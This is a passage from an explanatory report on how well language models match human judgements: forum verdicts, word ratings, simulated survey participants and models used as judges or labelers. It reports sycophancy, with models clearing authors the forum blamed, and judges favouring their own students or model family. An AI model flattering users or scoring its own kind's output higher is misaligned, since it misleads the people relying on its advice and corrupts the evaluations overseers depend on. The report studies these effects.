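The surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. The point-of-view edits retold the story without the forum's language, either in the first person or as a neutral account of what "the main person" did. The table's first column gives the share of posts on which a model's verdict varied across three runs with the original text. The other columns give the share of verdicts on edited posts that differed from the model's usual verdict on the original.

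| Model | Disagreed with itself | After a surface edit | After a point-of-view edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Surface edits had little effect on the verdicts beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, but point-of-view edits had a clear effect. The models chose among five verdicts, so some changes were small, such as from "the author is at fault" to "everyone is". But across all the edits to the stories, 58% of the verdict changes moved the author from blamed to cleared or the reverse.

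One explanation is that the models learned the forum's usual mix of verdicts and reproduce it when the prompt contains signs of the forum. In the original version, both the post and the instructions mention r/AmITheAsshole, and the model answers with the forum's codes. In the retellings, which have none of these, the models blamed one side alone less often and more often gave verdicts that everyone or no one was at fault. This shift is consistent with the explanation, because the great majority of the forum's verdicts blame one side alone.

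The first-person retellings provide some support for this. The original posts were in the first person, so these versions kept the poster's point of view and mainly lost the forum's language. They still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person versions, so most of the effect doesn't require a change of narrator.

The other explanation is that the models responded reasonably to a different story and a different question. A neutral account of a quarrel deserves less suspicion than one from someone involved in it. The rewriting may also have altered more than the voice. Two people checked 100 of the edited stories and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing the point of view can subtly affect how deliberate an action seems.

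For the first-person versions, the question also changed, from whether the author was "the asshole" to whether the author was at fault or in the wrong. The two questions can have different answers. A passenger who refuses to swap a reserved seat so that a parent can sit with a small child has done nothing wrong by the rules, but many people would still call the passenger an asshole.

Changing the instructions can greatly affect the verdict even when the story stays the same. A separate test on 1,200 texts varied whether the model had to explain itself before choosing a verdict and where the instructions appeared in the prompt. Pairs of these structured prompts produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time, a kappa of 0.55. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more consistent. It gave the same verdict under all three prompts for 69.2% of the texts when it reasoned at length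 first and 67.8% when it didn't.

These figures look worse than those for the edited stories partly because of how the researchers chose the texts. They took the same number of texts from each of four kinds of verdict, so the sample had many more cases in which a model had blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts were the least stable. The test shows that new instructions could account for much of the 24.3%, but the comparison with the edited stories does not show that the prompt matters more than the story.

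The present evidence doesn't rule out either explanation. A better experiment would combine each version of the story with each version of the instructions to measure the two effects separately. It would also need people to judge the retellings. If their verdicts changed as often as the models' did, and in the same direction, the models' changes would look sensible.

Some of the other edits added a sentence meant to influence the reader. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. The edit replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched from saying nobody was at fault to blaming him. The researchers present this case as typical of how unstable the verdicts are, but on average such statements raised the share of verdicts against the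 post's author by only 1.9 percentage points. The effect resembles the habit of judging narrators by their tone, though many people might also be less sympathetic to someone so sure of himself.

The study didn't compare any of these verdicts with the forum's, but its results imply that a model's score for agreement with the forum applies only to the wording and prompt used. The score could change by several points if either were different.

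### When models side with the author

Training on a source doesn't guarantee agreement with it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 posts on which the top comment was YTA ("you're the asshole") and told 11 models to answer only YTA or NTA ("not the asshole"). On average, the models answered NTA in 51% of cases. The posts came from older public collections, so the models could have been trained on many of them along with the replies. If the models had reliably recalled those verdicts, the figure would have been near zero.

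The researchers describe these posts as having a clear human consensus, but a top comment is weaker evidence than a clear consensus. Some threads may have been closely divided, and in those a model could disagree with the top comment while agreeing with about half the commenters. Such threads probably explain only part of a figure as high as 51%.

Cheng and colleagues suspect the cause is that developers train models further after pretraining, adjusting them towards answers that users rate highly. Their experiments with 1,604 people make this plausible. Participants rated the quality of a chatbot's answers about 9% higher when it took their side in a conflict than when it didn't. But the researchers didn't compare models before and after this further training, so they haven't shown that it caused the result.

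Training on the forum could also have contributed. Forum users clear authors more often than they blame them, so a model that learned to give the usual verdict when unsure would side with many authors whom the forum had blamed. This would lower its agreement with the forum on those posts. Testing the same model before and after its chatbot training would help separate the two causes.

Models' verdicts also depend on how researchers ask for them. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the story, with no request for a verdict, the share of responses that blamed the author fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Many responses gave practical advice and no clear verdict, but the software that sorted them classified too many as having none, so the true fall may be smaller. Still, a model that predicts the forum's verdicts fairly well when asked for a code may blame authors much less often in ordinary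 conversation.

Overall accuracy can hide this leniency. Suppose 70 of 100 posts are labeled NTA and 30 are labeled YTA. A model that matches 67 of the NTA labels and 15 of the YTA labels has an accuracy of 82% and a kappa of 0.52, yet it clears half the people the forum blamed. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for each verdict.

### People from outside the forum

The experiment by Chen and colleagues also allows a rare comparison between the forum's verdicts and other people's. Their dataset, MoralMoments, has 135 dilemmas from the forum and 54,827 verdicts from its users. The 2,159 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each gave a first verdict on two dilemmas before learning anything about the forum's opinion, so there are about 32 of these outside verdicts per dilemma.

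The published results imply that about 59% of these first verdicts matched the forum's majority. In the group that saw how the forum had split, people changed their verdict or lost confidence 15.9% of the time. The rate was 7.9% for those who had agreed with the majority and 27.3% for those who had disagreed. The 59% follows because 0.59 × 7.9 + 0.41 × 27.3 is roughly 15.9.

The forum's own members often disagree about these dilemmas too. On average, 34% of the comments on a post were in the minority, so a commenter picked at random would match the majority about 66% of the time, around seven percentage points more often than the participants did.

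The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. The forum's members may have distinctive norms, or they may agree with one another more because they read one another's comments. The survey participants may also live in different places from the forum's members. About 39% of participants lived in the United States and 24% in South Africa. Some participants may use the forum, which would make the gap smaller than it would be among people who don't. The posts are also at least five years older than the survey, and opinions may have changed since then.

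The researchers deliberately chose divisive posts, so these figures don't apply to the forum as a whole. On 105 of the 135 posts, at least 30% of the commenters were in the minority. Outsiders would presumably match the majority much more often on posts where nearly every commenter agreed.

### What a high score would support

The best evidence that a model predicts the forum's verdicts would be high agreement on posts newer than its training cutoff, in their original wording. Rewriting the posts would be a mistake here because it removes information that the commenters had and that a good predictor should use. The result would cover only the prompt tested and the method used to turn comments into labels. For example, a model that predicts the top comment's verdict well might do worse at predicting how the commenters split.

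The same score is weaker evidence for a claim about people in general, especially on divisive posts. A model that gave the forum's majority verdict on all 135 MoralMoments dilemmas would score perfectly against that label but match only about 59% of the participants' first verdicts. A developer who wants to make the broader claim should also score the model against the outsiders' verdicts.

Even a very high score on new posts adds little support to the claim that a model judges well. When almost everyone on the forum agrees, a model could reach the same verdict from the facts, from the author's tone or by tending to clear most authors. If only 55% of commenters take one side, the majority verdict is poor evidence of who was at fault, so matching it is poor evidence of good judgement. As with the quarrel over the bicycle, stable verdicts across different wordings don't establish that the model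 judges well. A more informative test would also change the facts and use new verdicts from people with no connection to the forum.

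## Word ratings and simulated survey participants

Psychologists have begun to collect word ratings and survey answers from language models instead of people. They check the models' output against published human data. Much of that data is free to download, so a model may have been trained on the same data used to check it.

### Norms for thousands of words

A word norm is the average rating that people give a word for some quality, such as how concrete or how familiar it is. "Blackbird" gets a high rating for concreteness and "hope" a low one. Psychologists use norms to design experiments. For example, to test whether people recognise concrete words faster than abstract ones, they need two lists of words that differ in concreteness but are equally familiar.

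Collecting norms from people is slow. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide to producing norms with language models, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) estimate that a person can rate about 1,000 words an hour and that most words need 10 to 20 raters. In *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate the familiarity of 928,000 German word forms. At 1,000 words an hour, collecting ten human ratings for each form would take more than 9,000 hours.

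The model receives much the same instructions as human raters, followed by a single word. Each word goes in a separate query so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Researchers often average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model gives probabilities of 0.1 to a rating of 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.4 to 5, the estimate is 4.3.

The table gives typical correlations with human ratings. The German figures for fine-tuned models come from words left out of the fine-tuning data.

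| Quality | Items | Unaided model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | English multi-word expressions | about 0.8 | – |
| Familiarity | English words | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Concreteness | German words | above 0.82 | – |
| Age at which people learn the word | German words | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Familiarity | German words | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Some of these correlations are close to the highest one could expect. If a set of average ratings has a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect measure of the rated quality would correlate with them at only √0.8, or about 0.89.

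### Ratings the model may have read

Published norms are usually spreadsheets with a word and its rating on each line. A model that has memorised the line for "freedom" can repeat that rating without being able to rate new words, which is what the model is needed for.

The norming guide suggests three ways to deal with this. If a model's training data are public, researchers can search them for the norms and use other words if they find any. With any model, they can use ratings that are very unlikely to be in its training data, preferably ones they collected themselves. Ratings published after the training cutoff are a weaker choice because outsiders can't verify the cutoff. Researchers can also use software to detect whether a given text was in a model's training data, but it misses some cases.

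New ratings are the most reliable of these, and the guide recommends collecting them for several thousand words when none exist. In the German study, Conde and colleagues paid people to rate the familiarity of about 11,000 words, and the unaided model's estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the new ratings. The correlation was between 0.41 and 0.67 in four older public datasets. If the model were repeating memorised ratings, one would expect it to agree more closely with the older ones. Their lower figures are probably because the older studies asked somewhat different questions, such as how familiar the object in a photograph was. Still, the model can't have memorised ratings that nobody had yet given. The new data don't rule out that it had read familiarity ratings for English words and applied them to the German translations.

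The guide also recommends using model ratings only to supplement human ones, and not relying on them for words that no one has rated. The German study, by several of the same researchers, concludes that researchers probably no longer need to collect concreteness ratings from people, except for words of special theoretical interest. These positions are hard to reconcile. A high correlation on a representative sample justifies some confidence in the model's ratings of other words in general, but not in its rating of any particular word.

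Across 2,010 words, the model's familiarity estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings, but the model severely underrated some words, most of them taboo. People gave *Hakenkreuz* ("swastika") an average familiarity of 6.35 out of 7, while the model gave it 1.02. The model also underrated *Ecktisch* ("corner table"), which got 5.75 from people and 1.06 from the model. A psychologist who used the estimates to choose offensive words for an experiment would make serious mistakes.

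### Where unaided models do badly

Models agree with people much less about some qualities of words than others. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' ratings with two public collections of human ratings of English words, known as norms. The Glasgow norms rate 5,553 words for qualities such as concreteness, familiarity and pleasantness. The Lancaster norms cover 39,707 words, and the study used their ratings of how strongly people experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, including taste, smell and sensations inside the body. The models generally agreed better with the Glasgow norms.

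The researchers suggest that models do worse on sensory ratings because they have no bodies, but some of the results don't fit this well. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, gave "lemon" a taste rating of 0.01 out of 5, while people gave it 4.45. But GPT-4o, which has no body either, gave it 4.49, and text alone is enough to learn that lemons have a strong taste. Gemma may just have handled the question badly. Models that had also trained on images did no better than the others on the ratings for vision.

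The distribution of the ratings could also explain part of the gap. Few words have much to do with taste or smell, so most ratings on those scales are close to zero. A rank correlation compares only the order of the words, so tiny differences among those low ratings affect it a lot. For taste and smell, the rank correlation was considerably lower than the ordinary correlation, which depends more on the few words with high ratings.

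Memorisation does not obviously explain the gap, because both collections had been public for years and a model that could reproduce any published norms would have done well on both. Recall could still have helped more with the Glasgow norms, since the Lancaster norms contain far more numbers to memorise and the web may have more copies of the Glasgow ones. Researchers could test this by having people rate new words on the same scales and checking whether each model's agreement falls.

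In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini and two other models could predict the memorability of words and sentences. The memorability scores came from experiments in which people saw a series of words or sentences and reported any they had seen before. An item's score is the share of correct responses to it. The unaided models' predictions had essentially no correlation with these scores, even when the prompt included three examples.

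GPT-4o-mini may not have been trained on the scores, so this may not be evidence that models don't recite published data. OpenAI released the model in July 2024, and the journal articles on the two datasets appeared in 2025 and 2026. The models may also have learned common beliefs about memory, which are often wrong. People's guesses about which sentences are memorable correlated at only 0.24 with the experimental results, and their guesses about pictures correlated negatively.

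After fine-tuning on about 500 words, the models explained 53% to 59% of the variance in the memorability of other words. For sentences, they explained 45% to 49% after fine-tuning on about 600 examples. The models may have had relevant information before fine-tuning but failed to use it when asked directly, or they may have learned the pattern from the examples. In either case, good agreement on concreteness would have been a poor guide to how well a model would predict memorability without fine-tuning.

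### Children's reaction times

Reaction times differ from ratings as a criterion because they measure behavior instead of stated judgments. In a lexical decision task, people press a button to show whether a string of letters is a real word, and they usually respond faster to familiar words. Brysbaert, Martinez and Reviriego Vasallo (2024) found that a model's familiarity estimates predicted performance on this task better than the best available word frequency counts.

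The German study also used data from primary school children and from groups of younger and older adults, who had all done the task with 1,152 words. The researchers compared the unaided model's familiarity estimates with those of a version fine-tuned on 6,000 ratings from adults. The fine-tuned estimates correlated most strongly with adults' performance, but for children the unaided estimates had the strongest correlation, ahead of word counts from children's books.

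Fine-tuning had therefore made the model agree more closely with adult raters and less closely with children's behaviour. Conde and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning biases the estimates towards the particular people, procedure and words used to collect the ratings. If they had checked the model only against more adult ratings, fine-tuning would have looked like an improvement for every purpose. However, the words in the children's data were all fairly common, so the comparison provides little evidence about rare words.

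A good match with reaction times is limited evidence that a model has not memorised human ratings, because those ratings also predict reaction times. In another German dataset, with 2,154 words, the correlation with reaction times was −0.53 for human familiarity ratings and −0.52 for the unaided model's estimates; both are negative because people respond faster to familiar words. A model that had memorised the human ratings would have done about as well. A stronger test would use a model whose training data researchers had searched and found to contain no such ratings.

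Schepens, Woloszyn and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Generate Useful Linguistic Corpora?*, avoided ratings by having models write stories. They gave GPT-3.5 the titles of 500 German children's books, asked for 20 stories per title, and counted how often each word occurred. Together with word length and other controls, these counts explained 67.8% of the variance in second-graders' reaction times, while counts from the actual books explained 67.2%. The advantage is small, but counts from eight of nine sets of model-written stories fit the younger children's times better than the book counts did.

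A model seems unlikely to reproduce memorised familiarity ratings through how often it uses each word in a story. It may have been trained on the children's books, but that alone wouldn't explain why its stories fit the children's times better than the books did. The advantage may come partly from a plainer vocabulary, since the story collections with fewer rare words tended to fit better.

### Simulated experiments

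Researchers also use models to simulate participants in surveys and experiments. They describe a person's age, gender and education, show the model what one group would see, and ask how that person would respond. The difference between the simulated groups' responses is the predicted effect.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to validate this method. In one of the largest, Hewitt and colleagues simulated 70 preregistered survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at about 0.85 with the effects in human participants. Cui and colleagues did the same for 156 experiments in psychology and management and found a correlation of about 0.5. In both projects, the models overestimated the effects on average. A correlation doesn't reveal this, because doubling every predicted effect would leave it unchanged.

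Cui and colleagues also found that, depending on the model, the simulations reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects reported in the original studies. But the simulations also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both figures applied to the same model, a researcher could learn almost nothing from a significant simulated result about whether the effect was significant in people, because the simulations would produce such results about as often for effects that were significant in people as for effects that were not.

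Models' answers tend to vary less than people's, which can produce many of these extra significant results. Suppose a message raises people's trust in vaccines by 0.1 points, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.14. The effect is smaller than its standard error, so it would usually not be significant. If a model doubles the effect to 0.2 and halves the standard deviation to 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.07. The simulated effect is then nearly three times its standard error and clearly significant.

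The human results contain errors as well. Many psychology experiments had too few participants to detect small effects, so some effects that were not significant in people may be real. Other published effects did not appear when researchers repeated the study. A model trained on the original article might still reproduce such an effect, which would count as a success in the comparison.

Researchers can rule out recall of published results by using experiments whose results were still unpublished at the model's training cutoff, but few do. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants, in which only the study by Hewitt and colleagues tested predictions on new scenarios. Recall is therefore a less likely explanation for the results of Hewitt and colleagues than for most others, although their correlation of 0.85 covers all 70 experiments, not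 just the new ones. New experiments may also repeat a familiar design in different words, so a model could predict their results from older studies of the same kind.

Researchers can also avoid published results by having a model predict the answers of particular people. In one project, researchers interviewed about 1,000 people at length, gave a model each person's interview, and had it answer a long-running American survey as that person. The model was 85% as accurate as the people were at repeating their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the model would have matched 68%. The model can't have memorised the individual answers, since the researchers had only just collected them. It may still have relied on what it had read about how Americans of a certain age and background usually answer. Comparing these predictions with ones based only on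 age, gender and education would show how much the interviews added.

### Why resemblance is not enough

Researchers who find that simulated and human results look alike in some studies often then simulate studies that nobody has run with people. Hullman and colleagues argue that the resemblance doesn't justify this. They consider simulations useful for exploratory work, such as choosing which of several designs to test on people. But they say a researcher who wants to replace people with a model in a study meant to confirm a hypothesis must satisfy two conditions, which they take from the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan.

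The first condition, "no training leakage", makes it possible to generalise from the items a researcher has tested. An item here is a scenario or question that participants see, and the loss is a number for how far the model's answer is from the human answer. The researcher wants the average loss on the tested items to be an unbiased estimate of the average loss on all the items of interest:

expected average loss on the tested items = average loss on all items of interest

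If the researcher places no restrictions on how items are chosen, this requires that the model was not trained on any item in the population the relevant items come from, including items that were not tested. The model will look more accurate than it is if it has read only the tested items, and less accurate than it is if it has read only the others.

The first exception is when the researcher tests every item of interest, which leaves nothing to generalise to. The second is when the researcher defines a finite set of items, such as every version of a bargaining game with two to six players and a budget of 10, 20 or 50 dollars, and tests a random sample of them. Items the model has memorised then tend to appear in the sample in the same proportion as in the whole set, so the average loss is unbiased even if some items leaked.

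Outsiders can seldom verify the condition because, as Hullman and colleagues note, the largest commercial models, which have imitated people best, usually come without public training data. Even when a model meets the condition, a low loss shows only that it predicts people's answers well. Those answers may still be wrong, as the forum's verdicts may be.

The second condition is that replacing human answers with the model's doesn't change the averages used to calculate the final result. A small average error doesn't guarantee this. Suppose supporters of two political parties each give $20 to a charity on average, but a model's predictions are $1 too high for one party and $1 too low for the other. If the parties are the same size, the average error is zero, but the simulation shows a false $2 difference between them.

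Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of the items correctly. A regression using those labels gave an estimate that was off by about 30%, and intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 40% of the time.

A researcher who uses a model to measure a concept, such as trust or familiarity, needs a validation sample, which is a random sample of the target items with new labels from people. Without these labels, the researcher can't know whether the model's errors distort the result. The researcher needs the sample even if there was no leakage, because a model that has never read any of the items can still make errors that differ between the groups being compared.

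### Correcting the model's average

A validation sample can also correct the errors it reveals. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 10,000 German words most ten-year-olds know. A model says "known" for 70% of them. The researcher picks 500 of the words at random and tests ten-year-olds on them. The model says "known" for 69% of these words, but the children know only 56%. The corrected estimate is the model's average on all the words plus the difference between the children and the model on the sample:

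0.70 + (0.56 − 0.69) = 0.57

The model overestimated the share by 13 percentage points on the random sample, so it probably overestimated it by about as much on the other words.

An error this large can occur even with fairly good agreement. Suppose the model wrongly marks 75 of the 500 words as "known" and 10 as "not known". It then marks 83% of the words correctly, with a kappa of 0.64. The average is still far off because most of the errors are in the same direction.

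The model makes the estimate somewhat more precise. Without it, the researcher would have only the children's 56% on 500 words, with a standard error of about 0.022. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.018, if we treat the 10,000 words as a sample from a larger vocabulary. To get the same precision without the model, the researcher would have to test the children on about 750 words.

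How much the model helps depends on how much its errors vary, not on its average error. If it had wrongly labelled 140 of the 500 words "known" and 75 "not known", it would have overestimated by the same 13 points, and the correction would still give 0.57. But the standard error would be about 0.029, so the researcher would do better to ignore the model. Hullman and colleagues expect modest gains in many behavioural studies because people's responses vary so much.

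Suppose the researcher now saves money by using 500 words from a published study of ten-year-olds, and the model has memorised that study. It says "known" for 57% of these words, and the children know 56%. The correction almost disappears:

0.70 + (0.56 − 0.57) = 0.69

If the children know about 57% of all 10,000 words, as the random sample suggested, this estimate is 12 points too high. It also looks more precise than the random sample's estimate. If the model disagrees with the published results on only five words, the standard error is about 0.006, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.68 to 0.70, compared with 0.53 to 0.61 for the random sample.

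The correction fails here because the model's errors on the published words are not typical of its errors on the rest. Memorisation would not cause this problem if the words were sampled at random. If the model had memorised results for 2,000 of the 10,000 words, a random sample of 500 would contain about 100 of them, and the sample's average error would still be a fair estimate of the overall average. Using published words can also bias the estimate when the model has memorised nothing, because researchers who study children often choose common words, on which a model may make fewer mistakes.

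A single correction for all the words is enough for an overall average, but not for comparing groups. In the example of the two political parties, the average error was zero, so an overall correction would change nothing and the false $2 difference would remain. The researcher would have to estimate the model's error separately for each party, which requires enough people from both in the validation sample.

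The correction also treats the answers in the validation sample as the truth. If the researcher asked parents which words ten-year-olds know instead of testing the children, the corrected figure would estimate what parents believe. If parents tend to overestimate their children's vocabulary, the estimate would be too high by the same amount, and having parents judge more words would not reduce that error.

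## Labels written by language models

Some benchmarks use labels written by a language model, which researchers call a judge. The judge scores each answer or picks the better of two, and developers treat its verdicts as the standard. Language models also write many of the examples on which developers fine-tune other models. When the same model does both, the labels and the training data share a source, as they do when a forum supplies both training text and votes.

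### From one model's habits to another's score

Suppose a developer has a large model answer 30,000 questions and then fine-tunes a smaller model, the student, on the answers. The large model tends to write in short sections with headings and end with a caution. Fine-tuning trains the student to predict the answers word by word, so it learns the headings and cautions along with the facts.

The developer then tests the student against a rival on new questions, with the large model as judge. If the judge favours text that resembles its own, the student wins some comparisons because of its headings and cautions. This can happen even if none of the test questions or verdicts were in the student's training data.

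A student model can pick up its teacher's opinions as well as its layout. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared students whose teachers leaned towards different demographic groups' opinions. The teachers only labelled task data for the students, but the students' opinions shifted in the same direction as their teachers' in every combination tested.

### The preference leakage experiment

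Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They used versions of the students without chatbot training because that training might already have exposed them to other models' answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

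The table shows how two judges scored the same pair of Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Both judges compared the same two students, so a difference in quality between the students can't explain the 18-point gap between the rows. The preference leakage score expresses this gap relative to each student's average win rate, which is 45.95% for GPT-4o's student and 54.05% for Gemini's:

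½ × [(55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05] = 18.4%

When two students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap in percentage points. The score combines the biases of both judges, so if the judges were equally biased, each would be giving its own student about 9 extra points.

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the score for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini was 24% with the Mistral students and 28% with the Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16% with the Mistral students and 22% with the Qwen students. But for GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both sets of students, so a model that judges its own student doesn't always favour it.

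The score also can't show which judge is wrong. Learning from Gemini might have made its student write more clearly, in which case Gemini was right to prefer the student's answers and GPT-4o missed the improvement. To check this, three people compared the students' answers to 100 questions. Compared with the majority human verdicts, Gemini's verdicts were the most biased towards its own students and Llama's were the least.

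The researchers varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Who wrote the student's training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but another series | 2.8% |

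The student in the second row was not trained on the judge's own writing. This matters in practice because a developer could avoid training on the judge's answers and still pass on the judge's tendencies through an intermediate model.

When the large models only chose between pairs of the student's own answers, and the student trained on those choices, the score fell to 5.2%. This suggests that much of the effect comes from imitating text.

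The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, but a small text classifier identified which of three students had written an answer with 82% accuracy. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. The remaining score may come from content, or from style that the rewriting missed.

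### Self-preference with quality held fixed

A judge may also prefer its own answers, which researchers call self-preference. This is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve to win. Even when the judge picks its own wrong answer, it may just be unable to tell which answer is correct. For example, a model that can't solve a mathematics problem may pick its own wrong answer over a correct one half the time, but it might pick a wrong answer from any other source just as often.

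In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured how much the judge's preference changed. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0%, which was 19.3 points more than it gave other models'.

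This control may remove some of the bias along with the confound. The replacement answers seem to have included some from models in the judge's own family, and if a Qwen judge favours all Qwen text, comparing its own answers with other Qwen answers understates that bias.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this family preference in four families of models from 2024. No judge assessed its own answers. To hold answer quality fixed, they compared different judges' support for the same family's answers. The Yi judge gave Yi models' answers 49.7% support, while the other three judges gave them 42.1% on average. Across the four families, the average advantage from having a same-family judge was 6.7 percentage points.

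With answer quality held fixed, the Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own families an advantage of 7.6 points. A simpler method, comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for others, would make the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's worse.

To check quality further, the researchers added verdicts from two people who didn't know which model had written each text. The family effect stayed the same, though the two people agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. The judge models also predicted their own family's text better, giving each token about twice the probability on average. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%, which is consistent with judges scoring predictable text higher but doesn't prove it.

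*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, that removed writing style as a factor. Ten models each chose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, then rated their own and one another's selections on a 7-point scale. Seven models rated their own selections higher. The average advantage was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar ratings.

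A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection half the time, compared with 10% by chance. A characteristic choice of content was therefore not enough to produce self-preference here, and wording may produce it elsewhere. Telling a judge that a selection was its own, rather than another model's, did raise the rating by about 0.4 points, whether or not the claim was true. Developers can easily hide the author's name from a judge, but the author's style is harder to hide.

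Even an advantage of a few points can change a ranking. Awuni and colleagues note that the median gap between adjacent models was 1.1 points among the top ten in one AlpacaEval 2.0 ranking.

### Do online arguments get worse as they go on?

Errors in model labels can also lead to false findings about people. Researchers who study online discussions have often used Google's automatic tool Perspective to label comments as toxic. Google is shutting down Perspective at the end of 2026, and language models are a likely replacement.

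Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared existing labels from crowd workers with labels from Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.25 million news comments. The share of comments labeled toxic falls by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply with the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points per level with Haiku's. By the fifth level, the rise is 4.7 points, in a collection where the crowd labeled 7.6% of comments toxic.

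Haiku's labels showed a false rise in toxicity among deeper replies, mainly because Haiku was more likely to flag comments containing "you", and deep replies usually address someone. It called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Rewriting "you" in the third person in a 5% sample removed two thirds of the false rise.

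The bias was just as strong for comments in which no rater had found anything toxic or insulting, and raters who saw the preceding comment didn't report a rise either. Both results make it less likely that Haiku was detecting real rudeness that the crowd missed. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the false rise larger.

Overall agreement with people doesn't reveal this kind of error. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every level from 0 to 6. A model catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments at level 0, 6% at level 1, and so on. Its kappa is a respectable 0.58, but its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 points per level. For the news comments, Yue and Vance proved that a model with a kappa of 0.9 could still produce an estimate anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

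Haiku's kappa was only 0.25, compared with 0.43 for a single rater, so an ordinary check should already have caused concern. Only two of the older classifiers had a kappa of at least 0.6 on the news comments. Neither reversed the direction of a pattern, but both had been trained partly on the same crowd's labels. Checking against a second language model would have helped little with the bias itself, because all seven that the researchers tested flagged harmless comments with many second-person words at least three times as often as those with none.

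About 1,000 human labels are enough to rule out the rise in toxicity that Haiku's labels show, if the comments are chosen with the researchers' method. It picks the comments that affect the trend most and are hardest to predict, then uses their human labels to correct the predictions for the rest. In simulations, the typical margin of error was 1.34 points per level with 250 labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. Even 8,000 labels would not be enough to tell whether toxicity falls slightly or stays level.

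Some questions need many more human labels. A reply to a toxic comment is 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a harmless one according to the crowd's labels, and 1.80 times as likely according to Haiku's. Detecting a model's error in this ratio usually took 8,000 to 16,000 human labels, and sometimes more, because people have to label both the comment and the reply.

### As good as another person

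Developers who use model labels often reply that people also disagree with one another, so no judge can match them all perfectly. A fair standard is therefore how well one person matches another, and some judges meet it. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI systems, six newly recruited annotators had an average kappa of 0.71 with the judge and 0.76 with one another. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judge's agreement with five experts was within the range of the experts' agreement with one another.

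*Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.80 between people and 0.78 to 0.82 for the judges it classed as human-like. These values are close partly because a judge had to be near the human average to be classed as human-like.

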